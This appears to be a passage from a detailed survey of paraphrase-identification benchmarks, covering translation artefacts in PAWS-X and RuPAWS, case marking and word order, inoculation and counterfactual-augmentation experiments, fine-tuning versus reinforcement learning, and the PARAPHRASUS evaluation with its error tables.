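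Separate translation can also affect results on a larger scale. In *Translation Artifacts in Cross-lingual Transfer Learning*, Artetxe, Labaka and Agirre (2020) studied XNLI, a natural language inference dataset whose translators also handled the two sentences of each pair separately. In every language, the first sentence entails the second in a third of the pairs. A model trained on the original English data answered "entailment" for 32.4% of the English pairs but only 27.0% on average in the other languages. Artetxe and colleagues attribute the drop to lower word overlap, which inference models tend to treat as a sign of non-entailment. Training on back-translated English raised accuracy in the other languages by about two points but did not clearly help on test data originally written in the test language.

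They did not run this experiment on PAWS-X, but the same mechanism would lead models to reject too many translated paraphrases. For future datasets, they recommend writing the examples in each language or translating whole documents at once. Showing translators both sentences of a PAWS pair would keep the names consistent, but it would also let one sentence influence the translation of the other, which Yang and colleagues wanted to avoid.

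Translation may also have weakened a clue in the English pairs, where paraphrases tend to share more word sequences than non-paraphrases do. *Beyond BLEU* (2026) scored PAWS-X pairs with BLEU, which measures the word sequences two texts share, and calculated how often a paraphrase pair scored higher than a non-paraphrase pair. This happened 70.5% of the time in English, 63% to 65% in German, French and Spanish, 59.4% in Chinese, 54.5% in Japanese and 53.4% in Korean, compared with 50% by chance. The paper attributes the low Japanese and Korean results to splitting the text into single characters. That can't explain the drop in German, French and Spanish, which put spaces between words as English does, so inconsistent translation is a more likely cause there.

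### Scores across languages

In 2019, Yang and colleagues tested multilingual BERT, a version of BERT pre-trained on text in 104 languages. The table shows its percent accuracy in four setups, with an average over the six languages other than English.

| Arrangement | English | French | Spanish | German | Chinese | Japanese | Korean | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot: trained on English only | – | 85.2 | 86.0 | 82.2 | 75.8 | 70.5 | 71.7 | 78.6 |
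| Test pairs machine-translated into English | – | 88.7 | 89.3 | 88.4 | 79.3 | 75.3 | 72.6 | 82.3 |
| Training pairs machine-translated into the test language | 93.5 | 89.3 | 89.0 | 85.3 | 82.3 | 79.2 | 79.9 | 84.2 |
| Trained on all seven languages | 93.8 | 90.8 | 90.7 | 89.2 | 85.4 | 83.1 | 83.9 | 87.2 |

Paraphrases make up 45.4% of the test pairs, so always answering "different" would score 54.6%. A bag-of-words model scored about the same, averaging 52.7% with translated training data and 55.2% with translated test data.

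Zero-shot accuracy was about 12 points higher in the three European languages than in the three Asian ones. Training on all seven languages cut that gap to about six points. Yang and colleagues suggest that the gap arose because their translation service handled the Asian languages less well and because those languages differ more from English. Translation quality cannot explain the zero-shot gap, since the zero-shot setup involves no machine translation.

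The quality of the human translations may be another cause. In *Translation Errors Significantly Impact Low-Resource Languages in Cross-Lingual Learning*, Agrawal, Fazili and Jyothi (2024) trained XLM-RoBERTa, a newer multilingual model, on the English pairs. They then tested it on the human translations and on machine translations of the same pairs.

| Test language | Human translation | Machine translation |
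|---|---|---|
| French | 91.6 | 91.2 |
| German | 90.9 | 92.3 |
| Spanish | 90.4 | 92.3 |
| Chinese | 84.2 | 88.6 |
| Korean | 80.8 | 85.7 |
| Japanese | 80.5 | 83.4 |

The model scored 95.9% in English, so switching to machine translation removed about a third of the gap between English and Korean, and slightly more of the gap between English and Chinese. Agrawal and colleagues conclude that the human translations in those two languages are inconsistent. But machine translation tends to be more literal than human translation, so the machine-translated pairs may have been easier.

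Having native speakers label the translated pairs would help settle the matter. Agrawal and colleagues did this for 200 XNLI examples per language. The new labels matched the originals for 90.5% of the English examples, but only 66.5% of the Hindi and 60% of the Urdu. PAWS-X doesn't include Hindi or Urdu, but the result shows how unreliable copied labels can be.

Yang and colleagues also counted how many of the seven languages their best model got right for each test pair.

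| Languages answered correctly | Pairs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32 | 1.6% |
| 1–2 | 52 | 2.6% |
| 3–4 | 140 | 7.0% |
| 5–6 | 542 | 27.1% |
| All 7 | 1,234 | 61.7% |

If the model's mistakes in one language were unrelated to its mistakes in the others, then given its accuracies, it would get only about 41% of the pairs right in every language and almost none wrong in every language. Much of the difficulty therefore comes from the pairs themselves. The 32 pairs it got wrong in every language include the mislabelled and faulty ones described earlier, whose faults translation carried into six more languages.

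The model was right in some languages and wrong in others for 734 pairs, or 37%. Each pair has the same label and English source in every language, so the difference must come from the translation or from how well the model handles each language. Yang and colleagues examined pairs the model got right in about half the languages and traced some of the errors to inconsistent translations of names.

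### Checking the labels again in Russian

For *RuPAWS*, Martynov, Krotova and colleagues (2022) also translated the English pairs instead of repeating the word swapping, but they had people judge the translated pairs. They first used language models to remove English pairs with unnatural sentences or dissimilar meanings. A translation system then produced several Russian versions of each sentence, and the researchers kept the one whose vector was closest to the English original's. After more filtering, two native speakers judged the best 10,119 pairs.

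The annotators decided whether both sentences in a pair were correct and understandable, and whether they were paraphrases. Martynov and colleagues kept the 8,814 correct pairs on which both annotators agreed, and 39% of these are paraphrases. They don't report how many labels changed, which would have shown how often translation alters the relation between two sentences.

The table shows three models' accuracy on the RuPAWS test set after training on ParaPhraser, an older Russian dataset of news headlines, with and without RuPAWS training pairs. RuBERT is a version of BERT for Russian.

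| Model | ParaPhraser only | ParaPhraser and RuPAWS |
|---|---|---|
| Bag of words | 35.0 | 46.3 |
| BiLSTM | 40.1 | 63.5 |
| RuBERT | 39.1 | 79.0 |

The test set has 741 paraphrases and 932 non-paraphrases, so always answering "different" would score 55.7% and always answering "same" 44.3%. Before training on RuPAWS, RuBERT scored lower than either, so it must have rejected at least 87 real paraphrases as well as accepting most of the non-paraphrases. Training on RuPAWS raised its score well above both, while its accuracy on ParaPhraser only fell from 85.0% to 84.6%. The BiLSTM lost eight points on ParaPhraser.

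Names were translated inconsistently in Russian too. The football club Red Star Belgrade appears in at least four forms, some of which keep the English name while others translate it. Martynov and colleagues report that 52% of the paraphrase pairs RuBERT wrongly rejected contain different translations of the same name. They don't report how common these mismatches are among the paraphrases it accepted, so it is unclear how many of the errors the mismatches caused.

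Martynov and colleagues also sorted the test pairs by type. Of the non-paraphrases, 75% swap names and 13% swap adjectives. RuBERT correctly classified 83% of the name swaps, 72% of the adjective swaps and less than 65% of each remaining type. The overall score therefore mostly reflects how well a model detects swapped names, which RuBERT handled best. Among the paraphrases, 47% replace words and 37% change the sentence structure.

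### Word order in languages with case endings

In English, word order usually shows who does what to whom. Many other languages mark these roles with case endings, and *Communication Drives the Emergence of Language Universals in Neural Agents* (2023) describes a well-documented trade-off between fixed word order and case marking. Languages with flexible word order, such as Russian, Tamil and Turkish, tend to have rich case systems, while English and Chinese have a more fixed order and little or no case marking.

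A simple Russian example shows what this does to a test like PAWS.

| Russian sentence | Meaning | Words shared with the first sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Anna lyubit Mariyu | Anna loves Maria | – |
| Mariyu lyubit Anna | Anna loves Maria | 3 of 3 |
| Mariya lyubit Annu | Maria loves Anna | 1 of 3 |

The second sentence reverses the order but keeps the meaning, except for emphasis. Reversing the roles means changing the endings, which produces different words. A program that only counts words would therefore label both comparisons correctly, even though PAWS was designed to defeat such programs.

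The same thing happens in actual RuPAWS pairs. "Can a good person become bad?" and "Can a bad person become good?" contain the same words in English. In Russian, "good" is "khoroshemu" in the first question and "khoroshim" in the second, and "bad" changes in the same way, so only four of the six words match. Martynov and colleagues found that 47% of RuPAWS non-paraphrases have an overlap above 0.5, counted in short word sequences, compared with 6% in ParaPhraser. More than half of the non-paraphrases are therefore at or below 0.5, even though the dataset is adversarial.

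Language models split words into smaller pieces, so they may still treat the different forms as closely related. A neural network can also learn to use endings in place of word order. *Studying the Inductive Biases of RNNs with Synthetic Variations of Natural Languages* (2019) trained networks on altered versions of English. In a version with flexible word order and a limited set of case endings, a network identified subjects with 96.0% accuracy and objects with 86.1%, compared with 95.7% and 90.0% in ordinary English.

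In Russian, a pair with swapped roles still tests whether a model can distinguish who did what, but the model can find the answer in the word endings. Because simple models fail on RuPAWS, Martynov and colleagues conclude that it measures sensitivity to word order and syntax. The bag-of-words model's failure is weak evidence for this, because translation may have changed so many words in the paraphrases that word overlap no longer separated them from the foils.

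One of their examples shows how much the meaning can depend on case endings. They list two sentences about Aker Yards and STX Europe as paraphrases, but their English glosses reverse which company buys the other. The first Russian sentence most naturally makes Aker Yards the buyer. However, neither foreign name has a case ending, so the grammar also allows STX Europe to be the buyer, as in the second sentence. The paraphrase label is correct only on this less natural reading.

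PAWS-X includes Korean and Japanese, which mark roles with particles attached to nouns. In the Korean version of the Derek pair, "Slovak" has the particle "eul" where Derek defeats Slovak and "i" where he becomes Slovak. Chinese has no such particles, so Chinese and Korean scores may reflect different uses of word order, even though the pairs come from the same English sentences.

In *A Morphology-Based Investigation of Positional Encodings*, Ghosh, Vashishth and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned BERT models for 22 languages without information about word position, which reduces a sentence to a bag of words. On most tasks, accuracy fell clearly less in languages with more varied word forms. The correlation between variety of word forms and loss of accuracy was about −0.88 for parsing sentence structure, but only −0.486 for PAWS-X. PAWS-X includes just six of the languages they studied, and with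 so few, a correlation at least that strong, in either direction, would arise by chance about a third of the time. The result is too uncertain to show whether word order matters less in Korean PAWS-X than in Chinese.

Clouâtre, Parthasarathi and colleagues (2022), in *Local Structure Matters Most in Most Languages*, shuffled the test sentences of eight multilingual tasks in 43 ways. On most tasks, accuracy depended mainly on whether neighbouring characters stayed together. The exception was PAWS-X, where moving whole chunks of a sentence lowered accuracy even when the text inside each chunk stayed intact. Models evidently still need the overall order to judge the translated pairs. But this result combines all seven languages, and the models had learned the task from English, so they may have relied on word order even where word endings would have been enough.

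Translated pairs also leave out some rewordings that the target language allows. English sentences seldom begin with the object, so their translations probably seldom do either. A Russian test made from PAWS would then contain few paraphrases like "Mariyu lyubit Anna" ("Anna loves Maria", with the object first), even though these could mislead a model that relies too heavily on word order.

### Starting from sentences in the language

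Adapting a translation to local readers doesn't solve this problem. In *KurdSTS*, Abas, Veisi and Ali (2025) machine-translated PAWS into Central Kurdish and had reviewers correct the language and replace foreign references. The flight from New York to Florida became one from Erbil to Sulaymaniyah, and Thanksgiving became the Kurdish festival of Newroz. The sentences are more familiar to Kurdish readers, but their structure still comes from English. Adaptation can also remove a difference in wording, since "New York" and "NYC" both became Erbil.

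*KOBEST* (2022) presents a set of Korean tests written by trained annotators. It argues for writing new tests instead of translating existing ones, because translated datasets can contain errors and are unlikely to test features particular to Korean.

*MahaParaphrase* (Jadhav, Shanbhag and colleagues, 2025) presents 4,000 paraphrase pairs and 4,000 non-paraphrase pairs in Marathi, an Indian language. The researchers started from a million sentences, taken mainly from news sources. Half of the pairs consist of two of these sentences. A language model turned each sentence into a vector, and the researchers provisionally labelled a pair as paraphrases if the cosine of the two vectors was between 0.8 and 0.99, and as non-paraphrases if it was lower. For the other half, they translated Marathi sentences into English and back, and kept the results whose cosine with the original was in the same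 range. Four native speakers then checked and corrected the data.

Jadhav and colleagues then sorted the pairs into five bands by Jaccard overlap, from 0–20% to 80–100%. The paraphrases in the Wikipedia part of PAWS average 84.5% overlap, so they would fall in the top band. In the Marathi data, that band includes a native change of word order, in which two sentences about the birth of Radhadevi use the same words in a different order. The lowest band includes two descriptions of a brother giving his sister gifts and praying for her happiness, which share 19% of their words. A dataset like this could show whether a model fails on foils with similar wording, on paraphrases with different wording, or on both.

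The labels are less convincing than the design. In the paper's example of a non-paraphrase from the top band, the two sentences are identical. In another example, both sentences report that 17% of applicants for a driving licence over the past two years did not know the traffic signs. The selection method may also limit the number of hard non-paraphrases. Swapping two names in a sentence usually changes its vector very little, so such a pair would start out labelled as a paraphrase and stay that way unless a human checker noticed the mistake.

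Of the five models, MahaBERT had the highest F1 score (88.7%) and multilingual BERT had the lowest (84.6%). Jadhav and colleagues give only one score per model, so the results don't show how accuracy changes from one band to the next. The bands also contain different numbers of paraphrases and non-paraphrases, so a model could gain some of its score from word overlap alone.

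## Learning a phenomenon or learning a dataset: experiments with controlled variation

Training on PAWS pairs raises BERT's accuracy on other PAWS pairs. BERT may have learned to use word order, or it may have learned regularities peculiar to PAWS. Since 2019 researchers have tried to tell these explanations apart, mainly in natural language inference, where a model usually gives a pair of sentences one of three labels. If the first sentence is true, the second must be true (entailment), must be false (contradiction), or could be true or false (neutral).

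### Inoculation

Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019), in *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning*, proposed a way to find out why a test set is hard. They take a model trained on an ordinary dataset, train it further on a small number of examples from the hard set, and test it on new examples from both. The name compares those few examples to a small dose of a pathogen. (The term now has another meaning. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) describes an unrelated technique that adds a system prompt to training data to limit unwanted side effects.)

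If the model recovers on the hard set and keeps its score on the ordinary data, Liu and colleagues conclude that the ordinary training data lacked examples like those in the hard set. If neither score changes, they conclude that the model has a more basic weakness. A drop in the score on the ordinary data means that the two datasets conflict, perhaps because one contains an artefact that the other lacks.

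They tried this on five inference test sets with ESIM and DecAtt, two of the models that Zhang and colleagues tested on PAWS. Both had been trained on MultiNLI, a large inference dataset. They used two other models for the sixth set, Adversarial SQuAD, which tests reading comprehension.

| Test set | What makes it hard | Result of inoculation |
|---|---|---|
| Word overlap | "and true is true" added to the second sentence | gap closes |
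| Negation | "and false is not true" added to the second sentence | gap closes |
| Spelling errors | misspelled words | little change |
| Length mismatch | "and true is true" added five times to the first sentence | little change |
| Numerical reasoning | comparisons of quantities | gap closes, ordinary score falls |
| Adversarial SQuAD | a misleading sentence added to the passage | about 60% of the gap closes, ordinary score falls |

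On the word-overlap and negation sets, ESIM needed only 100 examples to close over 90% of the performance gap. Liu and colleagues take this as evidence that something is missing from MultiNLI. But every example in the word-overlap set contains the same added phrase, so ESIM may have learned only to ignore that phrase.

Liu and colleagues looked for shortcuts in the numerical set because a model was unlikely to have learned arithmetic from so few examples. They found that three rules label 82% of the set correctly. The rules assign "contradiction" if neither sentence contains "more than" or "less than", "neutral" if the second sentence contains one of them, and "entailment" otherwise. They also warn that researchers learn little from inoculation when one label is much more common than the others, since a model can recover by learning to give that label. This warning applies to the Quora part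 of PAWS, where 72% of the development pairs are non-paraphrases.

### Varying one thing at a time

Liu and colleagues took their training and test examples from the same hard set, so a model could recover by learning that set's distribution and still fail on the same phenomenon elsewhere. Rozen, Shwartz and colleagues (2019) pointed out this flaw in *Diversify Your Datasets* and built datasets in which the training and test examples differ in one chosen respect.

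They started with MultiNLI sentences that contain the phenomenon they were studying, such as "Even our noble Saudi allies aren't willing to lend us their air bases". They made each sentence into a template by replacing at least four parts with blanks. Crowd workers supplied six fillings for each blank, each at most one word longer or shorter than the original text. Combining the fillings produced hundreds of sentences with nearly the same structure from each template. A rule-based program then generated a second sentence to pair with each one and labeled the pair.

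The Saudi sentence contains a dative, a verb with both a recipient and a thing given. English allows two orders, "lend us their bases" and "lend their bases to us", and linguists call the choice between them dative alternation. In one generated sentence, some allies have promised to lend Italy some of their land. This entails that they have promised to lend some of their land to Italy, and also that they have promised to lend some of their land, with no recipient named. The dataset labels "have promised to lend Italy" a contradiction, because Italy is now the thing lent. That label is debatable, since promising to lend Italy some land doesn't rule out also promising to lend Italy itself.

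The other phenomenon was comparing numbers. If a sentence says a marriage lasted "more than 7 years", it entails "more than 2 years", contradicts "less than 5 years", and is neutral toward "8 years".

Rozen and colleagues tested a BERT model trained only on MultiNLI, where its accuracy was 84.7%. The table shows its percentage accuracy on the new datasets.

| Dataset | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction | All |
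|---|---|---|---|---|
| Datives | 99.9 | none | 2.3 | 50.8 |
| Numbers | 50.3 | 1.7 | 55.3 | 39.8 |

Half the dative pairs are entailments, so BERT would score about the same as its 50.8% by always answering "entailment". The second sentence in these pairs uses almost no new words, and Rozen and colleagues attribute BERT's answers to this overlap. Models trained on QQP fail on PAWS in much the same way.

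Next they repeated the inoculation experiment, using different templates for training and testing. After 4,000 dative examples, accuracy on contradictions rose from nearly zero to about 90%, and accuracy on entailments was similar. Accuracy on MultiNLI fell by about two points. BERT needed more examples to learn numbers. It did well after 10,000 and was almost perfect after 100,000, with a loss of up to 6.5 points on MultiNLI. By Liu and colleagues' reasoning, both results point to a gap in MultiNLI rather than a weakness in BERT.

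In their controlled experiments, Rozen and colleagues called a template simple if it had fewer than 16 words and the phenomenon occurred near the top of the sentence's grammatical tree. Complex templates had more than 25 words, with the phenomenon deeper in the tree.

| Phenomenon | What differs between training and test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Datives | simple sentences, then complex ones | worse than training on complex sentences |
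| Datives | one verb, then another in the same templates | little difference |
| Numbers | simple sentences, then complex ones, or the reverse | gap of at most 3.2 points after 3,000 examples |
| Numbers | 30–49, then 60–79 or 200–299 | below 70% after 20,000 examples |

For datives, a model trained on complex sentences also handled simple ones, but training on simple sentences was not enough for complex ones. The paper plots this drop in performance but gives no figure. BERT had learned something that carried over to new verbs, but it still needed training examples of the construction in long sentences. A mixed training set, like the one in the inoculation experiment, hides this need because it contains sentences of every length.

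In the experiment on numbers, accuracy on the new ranges had apparently stopped rising by 20,000 examples, and Rozen and colleagues conclude that BERT has an inherent weakness after all. They suspect that it mostly memorised particular pairs of numbers. This is plausible, since the twenty numbers from 30 to 49 form only 400 ordered pairs, and 20,000 examples would show each pair about 50 times.

Even a model that scores nearly 70% may be doing little arithmetic. Each sentence has "more than", "less than" or neither before its number, which gives nine combinations. When both sentences give an exact number and the numbers differ, the answer is always "contradiction". In the other eight combinations, the phrases rule out one of the three labels, and a model needs the numbers to choose between the remaining two. If all nine combinations and both remaining labels were equally common, a model that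 ignored the numbers could score 1/9 + 8/9 × 1/2, or about 56%.

But the evidence doesn't show that the weakness is inherent. The inoculation experiment used numbers from 2 to 999, which form nearly a million ordered pairs. If Rozen and colleagues drew them evenly, 100,000 training examples could include at most about a tenth of those pairs, so BERT, which was almost perfect on new sentences, must have learned to compare many pairs it had never seen. Its failure on new ranges may come from training on only twenty numbers, in which case training on a wider range would fix it.

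Later studies have also used inoculation as a remedy, with mixed results. *Is My Model Using The Right Evidence?* (2021) reports that training RoBERTa on a few hundred altered examples about tables improved its answers to altered examples but worsened its answers to the originals. Petrov (2025), in *From Superficial Patterns to Semantic Understanding*, found that the small model ELECTRA scored nearly 90% on ordinary inference examples but 75% on slightly edited ones, and recovered to nearly 90% after training on some edited examples. Rozen and colleagues' concern about overfitting applies to that recovery too, and *Improving QA Model Performance with Cartographic Inoculation* (2024) raises it for question answering.

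### Small edits that change the label

To make counterfactually augmented data, people edit an example just enough to change its label, and a model trains on both versions. The edit is supposed to show the model which words matter. Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, explain how this can go wrong. In their example, the first sentence describes a lady's two children eating a pizza, and the second is "The two children near the lady are eating something". An editor changes "eating" to "drinking", which turns entailment into contradiction.

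The word "two" now appears in both versions, once with each label, so it seems irrelevant to the answer. A model that learns from such pairs may rely only on the verbs and miss the contradiction when the second sentence mentions three children. Joshi and He show mathematically, for a simple linear model, that this effect can make training on edited data worse than training on unedited data. The edits teach the model to ignore misleading features, but also every useful feature that the editors left unchanged.

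To test this on real data, they sorted human edits of SNLI, another large inference dataset, into six types. They trained RoBERTa on 700 original examples and 700 edits of a single type, and compared it with RoBERTa trained on 1,400 unedited examples. The table gives accuracy in percent on each type of edit.

| Training data | Word replaced | Words inserted | Phrase replaced | Number word changed | Negation changed | Words deleted |
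|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited examples | 75.2 | 74.9 | 76.8 | 74.4 | 69.3 | 65.8 |
| Word replaced | 79.7 | 68.6 | 71.5 | 69.9 | 66.0 | 61.8 |
| Words inserted | 67.8 | 79.3 | 70.5 | 66.3 | 55.0 | 69.8 |
| Phrase replaced | 77.1 | 76.4 | 75.3 | 71.3 | 66.8 | 70.2 |

Training on replaced words improved accuracy on replaced words by 4.5 points but lowered it on all five other types, by 4.7 points on average. Training on insertions lowered accuracy on four of the other five types, including a 14-point drop on negation. Training on replaced phrases gave more balanced results, probably because this broad category overlaps with the others.

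A second experiment, on yes-or-no questions about a passage, had more encouraging results. Training on examples with replaced words raised accuracy on all five types of edit in the test. Accuracy on insertions, for example, rose from 57.1% to 66.8%. But only 683 of the 9,427 training examples were edits, because training on edits alone had worked no better than guessing. Including the unedited questions may have kept the model from learning only one kind of change.

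Joshi and He then kept the training set at 1,400 examples and added one type of edit at a time, starting with insertions. Accuracy on MultiNLI, which has other kinds of text, rose as they added more types. This is their most direct evidence that variety helps. However, they added the types in only one order, so a single useful type could account for much of the rise.

More edited data of the same kind did not solve the problem. Above about 2,000 examples, ordinary SNLI data gave better results on MultiNLI than edited data. *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data* (2020) had already found that edited data had no advantage over the same amount of ordinary data, and linked the improvement from adding edits to greater variety in word sequences. The edits can also strengthen artefacts. Editors often made a contradiction by adding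 "not", and models trained on their work scored 49.6% on a test with misleading negations, against 57.5% for models trained on ordinary data.

Two papers responded by using GPT-3, a large language model, to make the edits more varied. In *CORE*, Dixit, Paranjape and colleagues (2022) retrieved related sentences from a large text collection and had GPT-3 use words from them in its edits. They tested the result on HANS, the adversarial inference set built from templates.

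| Training data | Accuracy on HANS |
|---|---|
| MultiNLI | 68.2 |
| MultiNLI and plain GPT-3 edits | 64.4 |
| MultiNLI and GPT-3 edits with retrieved words | 72.6 |
| The same, with a simpler retrieval method | 60.5 |

The plain edits relied on negation about twice as often as the edits with retrieved words, which fits Joshi and He's account. The varied edits helped even though about 40% of the labels in a sample were wrong. But the simpler retrieval method also gave GPT-3 outside words, and its edits did the most harm, so the gain depends on which words the search finds.

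*DISCO* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2022) used GPT-3 to fill gaps in sentences and another model to discard edits that did not change the label as intended. GPT-3's edits were more varied than human edits, with a self-BLEU of 0.23 against 0.79 (the score is higher when texts repeat the same word sequences). Training on GPT-3's edits raised accuracy by about six points on robustness tests and two points on outside datasets. The baseline models had no added data, so part of the gain could come from quantity rather than variety. The question remains open, and *PairCFR* (2024) cites several studies in which counterfactual data did not improve results on outside datasets.

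### Consequences for retraining on PAWS

BERT recovered on PAWS much as it did on both phenomena in Rozen and colleagues' inoculation experiment, where the test sentences were new but of the same kinds as the training sentences. Their controlled tests then exposed a limit for each phenomenon. The recovery on PAWS therefore doesn't show whether BERT learned to use word order in general.

DIIN's weaker ranking of Wikipedia pairs after training on the Quora part doesn't show whether it learned the phenomenon or the dataset either, because several things change at once. The weaker ranking could come from the longer sentences, as with the datives, or from the unfamiliar subject matter, the back-translated pairs or the smaller training set. A controlled experiment could, for example, train a model on pairs that swap names and test it on pairs of similar length that swap adjectives. If name swaps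 dominate PAWS as they do RuPAWS, a failure on adjectives would barely affect the score on an ordinary test split.

Joshi and He's results suggest another risk of retraining on PAWS, where most non-paraphrases come from a single kind of edit, word swapping. The model could become good at detecting swaps but less sensitive to a missing "not" or a changed figure, which swapping never produces. Mixing PAWS with ordinary data may reduce this risk, as it seems to have done with the yes-or-no questions. BERT's accuracy on QQP did not fall when Zhang and colleagues added PAWS pairs to its training data.

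These experiments can't show whether either effect occurs on PAWS, or how large it is. They concern a different task, and Rozen and colleagues used only 28 dative templates, while PAWS comes from tens of thousands of different sentences. PAWS also includes closely worded paraphrases, which guard against overlap bias, and the edited inference data has no such safeguard. More direct evidence comes from testing a PAWS-trained model on paraphrases made in other ways, as Michail and colleagues did with XLM-RoBERTa.

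### The same question for large language models

Newer studies have found similar patterns in large language models, though on tasks other than paraphrase identification. The closest is *Improving the OOD Performance of Closed-Source LLMs on NLI* (2025), in which Stacey, Alazraki and colleagues fine-tuned three commercial models on 10,000 SNLI examples. The table gives accuracy in percent for two of the models before and after fine-tuning.

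| Model | SNLI | Difficult outside datasets | Easier outside datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 85.0 → 92.5 | 64.8 → 59.6 | 83.0 → 79.6 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 82.4 → 92.6 | 76.9 → 65.9 | 79.2 → 81.4 |

Both models improved on the dataset they trained on and got worse on the difficult ones. The difficult datasets are those on which the fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini scored below 70%, which may exaggerate that model's drop but is less likely to explain Gemini's drop of 11 points. Both models still did much better on the difficult datasets than DeBERTa-large, which scored 48.4% after training on all of SNLI. Replacing some of the training examples with more complex ones made the drop smaller, much as complex sentences helped BERT with datives.

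*LLMs are Frequency Pattern Learners in Natural Language Inference* (2025) shows that models pick up one such regularity from inference datasets, a pattern in how common the words in the two sentences are, and that fine-tuning makes models rely on it more. *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues, 2025) found, in a controlled comparison with matched data, that models can generalise more flexibly from information in their prompt than from fine-tuning on it.

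Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) varied the rules of a task, as Rozen and colleagues varied the numbers. In *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, they trained a Llama model on a card game in which the player combines four numbers to make 24. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. Fine-tuning on example answers lowered success under the new rule from 11.5% to 3.4%. Reinforcement learning, which rewards the model's own correct answers, raised it from 11.5% to 15.0%.

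Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, traced much of this failure to the training examples. Two models fine-tuned on answers alone succeeded on 61% and 71% of ordinary hands, but on only 2% of hands with a number from 14 to 19, none of which appeared in training. Varying the value of the face cards during training helped with new rules but barely with new numbers, where success stayed at 3–4%. When the training examples included the reasoning as well as the answer, both models reached 80% on the new numbers. These worked solutions came from a model already trained on the game by reinforcement learning, so the experiment did not test fine-tuning alone.

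This is relevant to Rozen and colleagues' conclusion about numbers, because BERT also had to answer without intermediate steps. A model that first writes out the comparison might not have the same difficulty with a new range of numbers.

Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, add that earlier comparisons often gave fine-tuning less data than reinforcement learning. They trained models on mathematics problems and tested them on other kinds of reasoning. Fine-tuning did worse than reinforcement learning when it used one correct solution per problem, but about as well when it used about 138,000 solutions, as many as reinforcement learning had used. A mixture of solutions from two models did better. The larger sets also contained more of the rarer solution methods, which the fine-tuned models used more often on the new tasks.

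## PARAPHRASUS: a PAWS-trained model tested on ten datasets

Michail and colleagues began to doubt PAWS by accident, while comparing large language models on PAWS-X. The large models did little better than chance, and far worse than small BERT-type models trained on PAWS. As a check, the researchers tested both kinds of model on sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity from 0 to 5. The large models gave sensible answers, while the PAWS-trained models accepted many pairs with different meanings as paraphrases.

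Michail and colleagues object that the "adversarial mode of dataset creation" behind PAWS can limit the variety of its wording and hinder generalisation. The measurements of word overlap and sentence structure described earlier support the point about wording. They don't settle the point about generalisation, because a model trained on narrow data might still handle varied data. To test this, the researchers built PARAPHRASUS, a benchmark of ten datasets, and presented it at the COLING conference in January 2025.

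### Three challenges and ten datasets

Few datasets have paraphrase labels, but labels made for other tasks often show whether two sentences are paraphrases. If one sentence contradicts another, for example, they can't mean the same thing. Michail and colleagues used such labels to assemble sets with no paraphrases and sets with only paraphrases, and added three sets that contain both. The three resulting challenges are to classify pairs in the mixed sets, avoid false positives in the sets with no paraphrases, and find every paraphrase in the sets with only paraphrases.

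| Challenge | Dataset | Pairs | Paraphrases | Weight in the final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classify | PAWS-X | 14,000 | 44% | 11.1% |
| Classify | MRPC | 1,730 | 67% | 11.1% |
| Classify | STS-H | 338 | 32% | 11.1% |
| Avoid false positives | SNLI | 6,632 | none | 6.7% |
| Avoid false positives | ANLI | 798 | none | 6.7% |
| Avoid false positives | XNLI | 16,700 | none | 6.7% |
| Avoid false positives | STS | 706 | none | 6.7% |
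| Avoid false positives | SICK | 2,305 | none | 6.7% |
| Find all paraphrases | TRUE | 167 | all | 16.7% |
| Find all paraphrases | SIMP | 600 | all | 16.7% |

SNLI, ANLI and XNLI are natural language inference datasets. ANLI is adversarial, and the XNLI pairs are in five languages. Michail and colleagues used only pairs labelled neutral or contradiction. They also included each pair in reverse order, because the first sentence of an inference pair is usually longer than the second.

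People rated the pairs in STS for similarity and the pairs in SICK for relatedness. The benchmark uses only pairs rated 3 or lower, where 5, the top rating, indicates the same meaning.

The sentences in TRUE come from the guidelines for Abstract Meaning Representation, a system that represents the meaning of a sentence as a graph. The guidelines list differently worded sentences that share a graph, and n such sentences give n(n − 1)/2 pairs. For example, *True Paraphrases Test Set*, the dataset's public page, includes "I observed that the army moved quickly", "I observed the army moving quickly" and "I observed the quick movement of the army", which make three pairs. This dataset is unrelated to the TRUE benchmark from which Nahum and colleagues took their PAWS pairs.

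SIMP pairs sentences from texts written at different reading levels. It is more varied than TRUE but noisier, because a simplified sentence may lose part of the original's meaning.

STS-H is a new dataset of the STS pairs that people had rated between 4 and 5, where "very similar" is hardest to distinguish from "the same". A specialist in semantics and a student labelled all 338 pairs separately, then discussed the 56 on which they disagreed. The 13 pairs on which they still could not agree were labelled "not a paraphrase".

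The score for each dataset is the percentage of wrong answers. Michail and colleagues average these errors within each challenge and then average the three results:

E = (C + N + P) / 3

Here C is the average error on the three mixed datasets, N on the five without paraphrases, and P on the two with only paraphrases. A program that always answered "no" would have C = 47.7, N = 0 and P = 100, which gives E = 49.2. One that always answered "yes" would have E = 50.8. The formula gives these two programs almost the same score, which accuracy on a single dataset seldom does. It also gives small datasets a lot of influence. One pair in TRUE counts 250 times as much as one in XNLI, and ten changed answers on TRUE move E by a point.

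### The main comparison

Michail and colleagues fine-tuned the base version of XLM-RoBERTa, or XLM-R, on the English Wikipedia part of PAWS. They compared it with Llama 3 8B, a general language model with eight billion parameters, which they compressed to four bits per parameter and did not train further. In the plain prompt, they asked Llama whether two sentences "are paraphrases", and in another, whether they are "semantically equivalent".

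The table gives the error in percent. The column for always answering "no" follows from the share of paraphrases in each dataset.

| Dataset | Always "no" | XLM-R trained on PAWS | Llama, "paraphrases" | Llama, "semantically equivalent" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAWS-X | 44.0 | 15.2 | 44.7 | 40.7 |
| MRPC | 67.0 | 33.4 | 23.6 | 45.9 |
| STS-H | 32.2 | 54.1 | 56.2 | 37.6 |
| SNLI | 0 | 32.4 | 7.3 | 1.0 |
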